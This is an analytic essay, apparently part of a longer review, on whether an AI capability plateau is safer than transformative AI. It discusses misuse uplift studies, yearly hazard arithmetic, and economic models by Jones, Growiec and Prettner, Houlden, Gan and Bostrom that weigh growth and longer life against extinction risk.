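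AI helped much more with problems that people could solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert results. The study was small, with 10 people from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 with scientific or technical training, and participants knew whether they had AI.

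Together, the two studies suggest that AI has made expert knowledge much easier to get, but that a lack of practical skill remains a serious obstacle. This obstacle may shrink during a plateau. The models in the second study often did better alone than the novices using them, so people could get more help from the same models as they learn to use them. A plateau at the level of late 2026 would also leave people with much better models than either study tested.

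In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help beginners make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI classed GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "high capability", and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning under the company's own rules. These precautions don't prove that the models would help. If they were justified, however, AI that plateaued at its late-2026 level would already be capable enough for misuse to be a serious concern.

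### How defenders can use the time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when a dangerous ability first appears in the best models and when it becomes widely available. During this period, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments can lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier or by delaying the release of open models.

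Even during a plateau, attackers will probably gain access to a given AI ability eventually, because one that needs a world-class data centre today may run on a laptop in a couple of years. Inspectors would then have to watch far more people. Controlling nuclear weapons has required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that this control has worked to some extent because the weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no equally lasting bottleneck.

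Toner therefore wants governments to prepare for abilities that will spread. They could help power and water companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, monitor diseases more closely and stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also recommends adaptation alongside restrictions on AI itself.

A plateau makes adaptation easier because the threat stops changing. If AI keeps improving, defenders have to prepare for each new ability before the next one arrives, and Toner is pessimistic about their chances if several arrive within a few years. On a plateau, the last buffer may be short, but defenders can keep working on the same problem for decades after that buffer ends.

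The extra time helps only if people use it. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include resilience to AI, but most of the known funds are very small. Microsoft and OpenAI's Societal Resilience Fund, for example, has $2 million, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence about which measures work against AI-related threats. If a plateau began without a disaster, governments might see even less reason to fund these measures.

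### Why software is easier to defend than people

Defenders have a good chance of catching up with attackers in software security. A model that finds a flaw for an attacker can find the same flaw for the program's owner, who can then repair it. In a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77 percent of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. If AI stops improving, defenders can keep searching and repairing their code until the available models find very few flaws. An attacker with the same models would then find very few too.

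In practice, cyber defences will have gaps. Hospitals and factories use old machines that nobody updates, and programmers keep writing new code with new flaws. Companies also need to know that a security tool is reliable before they install it, while attackers can use tools without that assurance. But fixing these problems mostly requires money and organisation, and a long plateau gives people time to do it.

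Biological defences can't be sent out like software updates. Even if AI designs a vaccine quickly, people still have to test, manufacture and deliver it. Defenders also have to prepare for many dangerous pathogens, while an attacker needs only one. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that finds biology currently favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage. Many specialised biology tools are also freely available, and a survey of 375 of them found safeguards in only 3 percent.

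Attackers still need materials, equipment and skill, which gives defenders one advantage. Screening DNA orders can stop some attacks even when the knowledge is widely available. Cleaner indoor air, protective masks and drugs that act on whole families of viruses also protect against many diseases at once. Defence in biology could therefore catch up during a long plateau, but this would probably take decades and leave people exposed in the meantime.

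### From misuse to a yearly hazard

Suppose *N* groups can use a dangerous ability, a share *r* of them attempts a catastrophic attack each year, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*. The yearly hazard is then roughly

*h* ≈ *N* × *r* × *s*,

as long as the result is small. With made-up values of 1,000 groups, one attempt a year for every million groups and a 10 percent chance of success, *h* is 0.01 percent. If lower costs let 10,000 groups use the ability, *h* rises to 0.1 percent. If better defences then reduce the chance of success to 1 percent, it falls back to 0.01 percent.

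If *h* stays constant, the chance of surviving *T* years is

e^(−*hT*).

If *h* changes from year to year, the exponent contains the sum of the yearly hazards. The table shows how much it matters whether the hazard rises or falls from a starting value of 0.1 percent a year.

| Yearly hazard | Survive 100 years | Survive 200 years | Survive 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 90% | 82% | 37% |
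| Doubles every 50 years | 81% | 34% | almost 0% |
| Halves every 50 years | 95% | 93% | 93% |

Even a permanent plateau can be fairly safe if the annual risk of catastrophe from misuse falls fast enough. If that risk starts at about 0.1 percent and halves every 50 years, the risks for all future years add up to about 7.2 percent, so the chance of survival never falls below 93 percent. If the risk stays constant, however small it is, catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain.

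The real hazard might rise at first, as AI spreads, and fall later as defences improve. Suppose it is 0.5 percent a year for 20 years and 0.02 percent a year after that. The chance of surviving a century is then 89 percent, almost the same as with a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, but the chance of surviving a millennium is 74 percent, twice as high as with the constant hazard. Most of the first century's risk falls in the first 20 years, so early spending on defence would be especially valuable.

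No source measures *h*, and the closest evidence comes from forecasts of smaller disasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts how likely people were to accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, and the middle half ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference.

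Most of the forecasters had expected AI to help beginners much more than it did in the laboratory trial. When 65 of them answered again after learning the result, their median risk estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They also gave a median estimate of 0.7 percent for the case where a later trial found that 25 percent of beginners succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, but raised it to 1.5 percent if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over a century, the chance of at least one such epidemic is 26 percent at the lower rate and 78 percent at the higher rate.

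These figures are much higher than the chance that civilisation ends. COVID-19 killed far more than 100,000 people without coming close to ending it. If one in a hundred of these epidemics ended civilisation, a yearly epidemic risk of 1.5 percent would make *h* 0.015 percent, and the chance of surviving a millennium would be 86 percent. But one in a hundred is a guess, and the true share could be far smaller.

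### Whether more advanced AI would protect people

One argument against a plateau is that better AI would be the best defence against the misuse of weaker AI. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their most advanced models to find software flaws before attackers with older models can exploit them. Developers gradually lose this advantage during a plateau, although large companies could still run many more copies of the same model than a criminal could.

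If transformative AI would end the danger of misuse completely, even a risky transition could be safer than waiting. Suppose building it carries a one-time risk of catastrophe *p*, while a plateau has a constant yearly hazard *h*. The total risk on the plateau equals *p* after

*T* = −ln(1 − *p*) / *h*

years. With *p* at 10 percent and *h* at 0.1 percent, this takes about 105 years. With *h* at 0.01 percent, it takes about 1,050 years.

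But more advanced AI would also make new weapons possible, and defenders would have to start again with each one. Bengio and colleagues note that research on defence can itself speed up attacks. Better AI may not help much where attackers have a natural advantage, since even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. And if people can't control advanced AI, they can't safely rely on it for protection. If advanced AI only halved the yearly hazard, from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, the improved odds of survival would take about 210 years to offset the 10 percent gamble. If it raised the hazard, they would never offset it.

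The case for using advanced AI as a defence is strongest where AI can fix a weakness everywhere at once, as in software. The case is weaker in biology, because clean air, masks and DNA screening don't need transformative AI. A plateau therefore means losing some protection, but governments could have many of the most important defences without more advanced AI.

### A plateau in a vulnerable world

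Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, from 2019, gives a more general reason to worry about a plateau that comes too late. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually give people abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they move far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation, he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population or an equally severe economic collapse.

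Ćirković explains in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the condition has three parts. States have a limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has a limited ability to solve problems that require global cooperation, and people have very diverse motives. A few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them, a group Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual".

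A plateau that begins before AI makes mass destruction easy avoids that danger. If it begins afterwards, the danger remains, and the access effect gives more and more of the apocalyptic residual the means to carry out an attack. Such a plateau can last only if defences become good enough, governments prevent nearly every attack, or almost nobody wants to carry one out. Near-perfect prevention might require the kind of surveillance that also makes lasting tyranny easier.

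Ćirković criticises the urn metaphor because inventors don't draw technologies at random. He proposes mapping which technologies depend on which others, so that people can spot dangerous ones in advance and direct research away from them. For AI, this would mean trying to find the dangerous level of capability before choosing where to stop. That is difficult because the same general abilities are useful for both medicine and weapons, and developers could not tell whether their 2025 models had reached that level.

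He also argues that totalitarian governments and ideologies radicalise many members of the apocalyptic residual, so resisting totalitarianism would reduce the number of people who want to attack. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which illustrates the idea but is not evidence for it. If he is right, harsh surveillance could create more of the people it is supposed to stop.

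Even a plateau that begins below the dangerous level may not stay there, because other technologies would continue to advance. Cheaper laboratory equipment or simpler methods in biology could let someone build a weapon with the help of AI that is harmless today. To keep the hazard low, people would have to watch those technologies as well as AI for as long as the plateau lasted.

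## How economists weigh growth against extinction

To weigh growth against the risk of extinction, economists usually start from what people already pay to avoid small risks of death. They then calculate how much extra consumption or longer life would make up for a given risk of extinction. The main calculations, by Charles Jones of Stanford University and by Growiec and Prettner, use nearly the same mathematics but reach very different answers. Jones finds that fairly risk-averse people should accept an extinction risk of about 5 percent in exchange for much faster growth. Growiec and Prettner put the limit below a third of 1 percent, even though they assume less risk aversion and three times as much growth. Most of the gap comes from the different values they and Jones assign to a year of life.

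### When to switch the AI off

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but has a probability *δ* of ending the world in each year of use. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to run it. To keep the algebra simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk from those years arrive on the first day, and that if people survive, they consume the higher amount forever.

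After *T* years of use, consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance of having survived is e^(−*δT*). If *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing a person gets in a year from consuming *c*, and death scores zero, expected welfare is proportional to

e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)).

One more year of AI raises consumption by the proportion *g*. This is worth *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the wellbeing from one more dollar. It also brings a probability *δ* of losing *u*(*c*). Society should stop when the cost has risen to equal the benefit, which happens when

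*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* / *δ*.

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population and the discount rate cancel out because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

Jones estimates *v* for the United States from the value of a statistical life. If a 40-year-old with 40 years left values their life at $10 million, each year is worth $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, *g*/*δ* is 10. Society should therefore run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

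How long this takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses value. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, *v* is 6 plus the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10 percent growth. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, so society should accept a one-in-three risk of extinction.

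If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead, *g*/*δ* is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on. The answer changes at a yearly risk of 1.67 percent, and nobody can estimate the danger of AI that precisely. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

In this model, a one-in-three risk of extinction is the level that maximizes expected wellbeing, not the highest that society would accept. After 40 years of AI, a 0.67 chance of survival times a wellbeing of 10 gives an expected wellbeing of 6.7, only 12 percent more than the 6 without AI. Running the AI for longer would still be better than never using it, up to about 95 years, when the total risk reaches 61 percent.

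Poorer people should be more willing to risk extinction for growth, because extra consumption is worth more to them. On the same logarithmic curve, someone with a tenth of average American consumption values a year of life at only 3.7 years of their own consumption. At the 2 percent risk that makes the average American refuse, this person would want to run the AI for 13 years and accept a 23 percent chance of extinction. A plateau chosen by rich countries could therefore be bad for poor ones, if the growth would have reached them.

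### Why even infinite wealth may add little

Jones uses *γ* for risk aversion, with *γ* = 1 for logarithmic utility. A higher *γ* means that extra consumption loses value faster, and it changes the result greatly. The yearly risk in this table is 1 percent.

| Risk aversion *γ* | Best increase in consumption | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
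| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

The reason is that wellbeing has a ceiling when *γ* is above 1. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's average and *γ* is 2, the curve that fits a life-year value of 6 is

*u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*.

An average American scores 6 today. Doubling consumption raises the score to 6.5, and multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9. The score can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would improve a year of life by only a sixth. At *γ* = 3 the ceiling is 6.5, and the maximum gain is a twelfth. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, which is why it can justify such large gambles.

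Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, relays economist Philip Trammell's point that new medicines, foods and electronics let people live better than even unlimited wealth would have allowed a thousand years ago. If inventions keep raising the ceiling on how well people can live, a curve fitted to people's choices today understates what transformative AI could offer. But new products would also appear during a plateau, so only those that AI would bring sooner, or that nobody would otherwise invent, count as a loss from the plateau.

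### A single decision

Jones's second model is closer to the choice between a plateau and the transformative path. Society either adopts the AI permanently or never does, and the whole risk comes at the moment of adoption. If *U* is total discounted wellbeing, adopting is worthwhile as long as the risk is below

*δ** = 1 − *U*(without AI) / *U*(with AI).

This is a break-even risk, with the value of the plateau calculated from growth and mortality instead of assumed.

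Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. Jones discounts the future at an effective 2 percent a year, half of which comes from mortality. With *γ* = 2, the score of 7 − 1/*c* adds up over all future years to

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325.

The 350 is what people would get if they lived at the ceiling from the start, and the 25 is what they lose by taking time to approach it. With 10 percent growth, they approach it faster and lose only 1/0.12, or 8.3. The total is then 341.7, and the break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

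Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate, and a "singularity" that makes consumption infinite at once. His break-even risks are:

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

At *γ* = 2, going from 10 percent growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable extinction risk by only about two percentage points, because 10 percent growth already brings people close to the ceiling on utility. At *γ* = 1 or below, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason to doubt that logarithmic utility holds at such extremes.

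Ten percent growth is also far more than most economists expect. They forecast 3.5 percent if AI progresses rapidly, and at that rate the same formula gives a break-even risk of about 10 percent for logarithmic utility and 2 percent for *γ* = 2.

### Why longer life counts for so much

A person who cares about staying alive has no reason to distinguish between a 1 percent risk of dying from cancer and a 1 percent risk of dying because AI kills everyone. As Jones puts it, lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Extra consumption can make a year better only up to a limit, but longer life adds more years.

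In the example with *γ* = 2, halving the death rate lowers the effective discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent. This raises the value of living at the ceiling from 7/0.02 = 350 to 7/0.015 = 467, a gain seven times as large as the gain from faster growth. An AI that halved mortality but had no effect on the economy would still have a break-even risk of 26 percent, almost as high as the 29 percent for an AI that did both.

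These figures assume that mortality never falls without AI. If researchers on a plateau also halved it, but 40 years later, the break-even risk would be about 18 percent instead of 29 percent. If they halved it immediately, the break-even risk would be 4 percent. The case for taking a large gamble at *γ* = 2 therefore depends on medical advances that researchers on a plateau would make very late or never.

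Jones finds that giving the future more weight can either lower or raise the extinction risk worth accepting for AI. When he lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, the break-even risk for infinite consumption with *γ* = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the break-even risk from 30 to 91 percent, because longer lives benefit every later generation and those generations now count for more.

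Much of this result comes from population size. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so when fewer people die, more people are alive at any time. He gives a second example to show that the result doesn't depend on permanently faster population growth. In that example, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, so the population still doubles. A planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50 percent for this change.

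If births fell along with deaths, so that the population stayed the same, Jones's planner would see no benefit from longer life, because the planner adds up wellbeing across everyone alive and values one 200-year life the same as two 100-year lives. The break-even risk at *γ* = 2 would drop back to 4.9 percent. People facing their own deaths do care about the difference, which is why Bostrom's 2026 model counts the life years of people already alive.

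### A much stricter limit

Growiec and Prettner also compare welfare with and without transformative AI, in a paper they first released in 2025 and revised in April 2026. They write risk aversion as *θ* and use

*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1 − *θ*) − 1) / (1 − *θ*),

where *C* = 1 is the consumption at which life has no positive value. At *θ* = 1 this becomes the logarithm of *C*, and above 1 it has a ceiling, just as in Jones's model. They leave out longer life.

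With *θ* = 1, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 45 percent if AI would raise growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, people discount the future at 3 percent, and misaligned AI would kill everyone immediately. With *θ* = 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit is 0.28 percent. One passage in the paper mistakenly gives this limit as 0.0028 percent, but the table shows 0.0028 as a probability, and the later discussion correctly converts it to 0.28 percent.

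They also find that, on the same assumptions with *θ* = 1.5, society should accept AI that is certain to cause extinction if the extinction is at least 196 years away. This threshold describes the same loss as the 0.28 percent limit, though it sounds more reckless. At 3 percent discounting, everything after the 196th year makes up only about 0.28 percent of the value of the future, so people who object to trading away all later generations are objecting to the discount rate.

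Even with logarithmic utility, Growiec and Prettner find that if AI is coming anyway with a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, people should be willing to give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to remove that risk. That would leave them with an eighth of their consumption, but at 30 percent growth they would make up the loss in about seven years. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what people could afford to pay today, before any of that growth has happened.

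The people who decide may be less cautious than the public. Growiec and Prettner note that a few political leaders or company executives could take the gamble for everyone, and that the careers of such people suggest an unusually low aversion to risk. The results for *θ* = 1 or less partly represent that situation.

### What a year of life is worth

Neither paper explains why the two limits are so far apart, but the published results are enough to work it out. The missing quantity is how far Growiec and Prettner's starting consumption, *C*₀, lies above the level at which life is worth nothing.

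With *θ* = 1, welfare multiplied by the discount rate *ρ* is simply ln *C*₀ + *g*/*ρ*. Growth of 1.75 percent gives ln *C*₀ + 0.58, and growth of 30 percent gives ln *C*₀ + 10. The break-even risk is therefore

9.42 / (ln *C*₀ + 10).

Growiec and Prettner's table gives 0.4536 for this case, which implies that ln *C*₀ is about 10.76 and *C*₀ about 47,000. With the same *C*₀, the formula for *θ* = 1.5 gives a break-even risk of 0.0028, which matches their table and confirms both the starting value and the slip in the text.

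A starting value of 47,000 looks like yearly American consumption in dollars, which would mean that life becomes worthless at about one dollar a year. With *θ* = 1.5, the value of a year of life in years of consumption is

*v* = 2 × (√47,000 − 1) ≈ 430,

compared with 6 in Jones's model. At Jones's figure of $40,000 for yearly consumption, people would value a single year of life at about $17 million instead of $250,000.

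The next table uses Growiec and Prettner's model with only starting consumption changed, so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

| *θ* | Value of a life-year implied by their tables | Their break-even risk | Break-even risk if a life-year is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 years of consumption | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

At *θ* = 1.5, this change alone raises the acceptable risk more than fiftyfold. Jones's model gives an acceptable risk of 14 percent for the same risk aversion and 30 percent growth, so the remaining differences between the papers have little effect.

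Jones fits his curve to real choices, and nobody pays $17 million for an extra year of life, but the curve is implausible at low levels of consumption. With *γ* = 2, it gives life no value at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and negative value below that. With *γ* = 3, the level is about $11,000. The 800 million people in extreme poverty live on far less, and presumably most of them don't think they would be better off dead.

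When *γ* is 2 or more, a curve of this form implies that the lives of the poor have no value unless it greatly overstates what Americans pay for safety. The formula was designed for modest changes in consumption, but both papers apply it to everything from bare survival to extreme wealth. Jones's figures are more believable as a guide to acceptable risk because they fit how people behave at the income levels where the decision will probably be made, though they could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

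Growiec and Prettner raise a related doubt about using a single number, *θ*, to describe both how much people want to smooth consumption over their lives and how much risk of extinction humanity should accept. Evidence about the first may be of little use in judging the second.

### A plateau with dangers of its own

Both models treat life without transformative AI as free of catastrophe, although existing AI could still help someone cause one. Growiec and Prettner point out that background risks such as pandemics and nuclear war add to the discount rate if their yearly hazard is constant and the same with and without transformative AI. The hazard then barely changes the break-even risk.

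The acceptable risk from transformative AI is higher if it would also end dangers that persist on the plateau. If misuse on the plateau carries a 0.1 percent yearly hazard of extinction that transformative AI would remove, Jones's break-even risk at *γ* = 2 and 10 percent growth rises from 4.9 to 9.6 percent. Growiec and Prettner's limit at *θ* = 1.5 rises from 0.28 to 3.5 percent. Even a hazard of 0.01 percent a year would double the 0.28 percent limit. That limit therefore holds only if the plateau is almost perfectly safe or transformative AI would not remove its dangers.

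Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that AI could reduce or increase background risk, but they think misaligned AI is several orders of magnitude more dangerous than the background risks it might remove. Someone who agrees should refuse the gamble even at the higher limit.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticise more generally the assumption that stagnation is safe. If a dangerous technology already exists, further development can reduce risk by bringing protective technology sooner and by making people richer and therefore more willing to pay for safety. They find that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases consumption and reduces risk.

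This is a good argument against halting all technology, but it applies less clearly to an AI plateau, because other protective technology can still improve during one.

### Waiting for safer AI

Society could also delay transformative AI instead of building it now or accepting a permanent plateau. Jones notes that delay could be best because investment in safety might lower the risk.

Houlden extends Jones's first model to include this option. He first lets the economy grow at 2 percent a year when the AI is off. If utility is almost logarithmic and AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, the best length of time to use it falls from 37 years to 15, because people would get part of the growth without it.

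He then tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent, assuming AI would bring 30 percent growth. The effect on welfare ranges from a loss of about 0.4 percent to a gain of 3.27 percent. The pause helps only when risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is also low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9 percent. A pause is worth less to more risk-averse people, probably because they would run the AI only briefly anyway and so face little total risk for the pause to reduce.

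Houlden also calculates the best length for a pause if the risk falls by 10 or 20 percent with each year of waiting. In his original table, many cases justify no pause, but those results are unreliable. In August 2025 he reported that, because of an error, his code had picked pause lengths that were better than similar lengths but not necessarily the best overall. He left the old table in place and linked to new code, under which some of those cases do justify a pause.

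Jones's second model gives a simpler illustration. Suppose building AI today carries a 10 percent risk, safety research halves this risk every five years, and *γ* is 2. If AI brings 10 percent growth but no medical progress, building it is better than a permanent plateau after about six years, but the best time to build it is after about 18 years, when the risk has fallen below 1 percent. People lose little by waiting because their utility is already near its ceiling. If AI would also halve mortality, the best delay is only six or seven years, and society should accept a risk of about 4 percent.

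All such results depend on how quickly research reduces the risk, which Gan (2026) says nobody knows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a company that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger AI and research on safety, while a regulator limits both the monthly risk and the total delay. The scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and covers the transition from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts in almost everything. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe.

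In Gan's main policy, the company first puts all its computing power into safety and then follows its original development path. By then it has more computing power, so it can develop AI at the original pace with only a small share and use the rest for safety. One version of this policy reduces the risk to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

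The regulator in this scenario limits both danger and delay, and allows a delay of up to 12 months. It can meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. Otherwise, it has to accept either more danger or a longer wait. Gan also counts the danger of keeping the current model in use, which continues throughout a pause.

Society can also spend more on safety without delaying AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses the same $10 million value of life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending about 5 percent of GDP a year to avoid it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1 percent of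 GDP is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

### One death in ten, or a one-in-ten chance of extinction

Jones treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, because each person's chance of dying is 10 percent either way. He acknowledges that many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and that this view could lower the limits on acceptable risk.

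Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, explain when the two differ. Let *m* be the yearly chance that an individual dies of ordinary causes and *M* the yearly chance of human extinction. A purely selfish person gives consumption in *t* years a weight of

(1 − *m*)^*t* × (1 − *M*)^*t*,

because they have to survive both dangers to enjoy it. The two risks are interchangeable. But someone who cares equally about all later members of their family can rely on births to replace deaths. If the family stays the same size, the weight is just (1 − *M*)^*t*. Having children protects the family against individual deaths, but nothing protects it against extinction.

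With *m* at 1 percent and *M* at 0.1 percent, the selfish person discounts the future at about 1.1 percent a year and the family at only 0.1 percent. Doubling the extinction risk raises the selfish person's discount rate only to about 1.2 percent but doubles the family's to 0.2 percent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that, paradoxically, people who learn that extinction is more likely become more impatient, which weakens their incentive to invest in preventing it. However, prevention can also achieve more when the risk is higher, so the overall incentive to make a particular investment could rise or fall.

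The equivalence in Jones's model also depends on the assumption that the population never recovers from losses. Birth and death rates stay constant, so a population that loses a tenth of its members remains a tenth smaller forever. Real populations usually recover after wars and plagues. If the model's population returned to its previous path after 30 years, the loss at *γ* = 2 would be about 4 percent of future welfare instead of 10 percent. A 10 percent chance of extinction would still reduce expected future welfare by the full 10 percent, because nobody would be left to rebuild the population.

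If extinction is worse than the deaths it causes, the break-even risks are too high. Suppose it also destroys something, such as human culture or the achievements of earlier generations, that is as valuable as all the wellbeing Jones counts. Extinction is then twice as bad, and every break-even risk falls by half. At *γ* = 2, society should accept a risk of up to about 2.4 percent for faster growth alone, or 14.5 percent if AI would also halve mortality.

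## Whether people alive today would gain from the gamble

Most people alive today will die of old age or disease unless medicine improves enormously. If transformative AI could save them, they have a personal reason to accept some risk that it kills everyone. Bostrom calculates how much risk in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a February 2026 working paper. Unlike Jones, who adds up wellbeing across all generations, Bostrom counts only the years that existing people have left. On his simplest assumptions, superintelligence would lengthen their lives on average even if it had a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. That result changes a great deal if researchers could also cure ageing during a plateau, or if people care about anything besides how long they live.

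### The surgery analogy

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of a fatal heart attack each day. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, the patient will live many more years in better health. Whether to operate depends on the odds, how much the patient values later years, and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

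Whoever launches superintelligence takes the risk on everyone's behalf, unlike a patient who chooses a risky treatment only for themselves. A failed launch might also kill everyone, whereas other people live on after a patient dies.

Bostrom deliberately takes the person-affecting view, which leaves out the loss of future generations. In the forum discussion of the paper, he writes that he would not argue that this view is correct or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated moral view and wants to know what that part implies.

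### The go/no-go formula

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. It uses these quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the launch kills everyone
- *m*₀, the yearly chance of death without superintelligence
- *m*₁, the yearly chance of death after a successful launch
- *q*₀ and *q*₁, the quality of a year of life without superintelligence and after a successful launch

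If the yearly chance of death stays at *m*, a person can expect to live another 1/*m* years. The launch therefore gives people more quality-adjusted life on average if

(1 − *p*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ > *q*₀/*m*₀,

which is the same as

*p* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, and he rounds the difference. After a successful launch, he assumes that everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives 1,400 years. If life is equally good either way, the break-even risk is

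1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent.

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 a person would otherwise have left, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If each year after the launch were also twice as good, the break-even risk would rise to 66.7 percent in this case and to 98.6 percent for the longer lifespan considered earlier.

These limits apply to the risk of extinction. Bostrom points out that a misaligned AI might not kill everyone, so the acceptable risk of misalignment could be even higher, plausibly 100 percent. A limit of 100 percent would require a misaligned AI to give at least some survivors very long lives, which is an optimistic assumption.

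Failure could also be worse than death. One commenter on the forum worries that powerful people might align AI to their own interests and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If every failure meant 1,400 years of misery, with each year as bad as an ordinary year is good, the break-even risk would fall from 97 to 49 percent.

### What better medicine on a plateau would change

In calculating his 97 percent figure, Bostrom assumes that people on the plateau never live longer than they do now. The table shows new calculations, not Bostrom's, that apply his model to other plateaus. They assume that life is equally good on both paths and that a successful launch ends ageing and the danger of misuse.

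| Plateau | Average years left on the plateau | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy stays the same | 40 | 97.1% |
| The same, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from misuse | 38 | 97.3% |
| Better medicine adds 20 years | 60 | 96% |
| Researchers cure ageing after 40 years | 540 | 61% |
| Researchers cure ageing after 20 years | 865 | 38% |
| Researchers cure ageing immediately | 1,400 | 0% |
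| The same, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from misuse | 583 | 58% |

Ordinary medical progress makes almost no difference, because 40 and 60 years are both tiny compared with 1,400. But a cure for ageing matters a lot even if it takes 40 years, because about 37 percent of people now alive would live to benefit from it.

The danger of misuse also matters far more once ageing is cured. When people die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year, an extra 0.1 percent from misuse barely shortens their lives. If the death rate from other causes falls to 0.07 percent, misuse becomes the most likely cause of death, and people have a strong reason to accept some risk to eliminate that danger.

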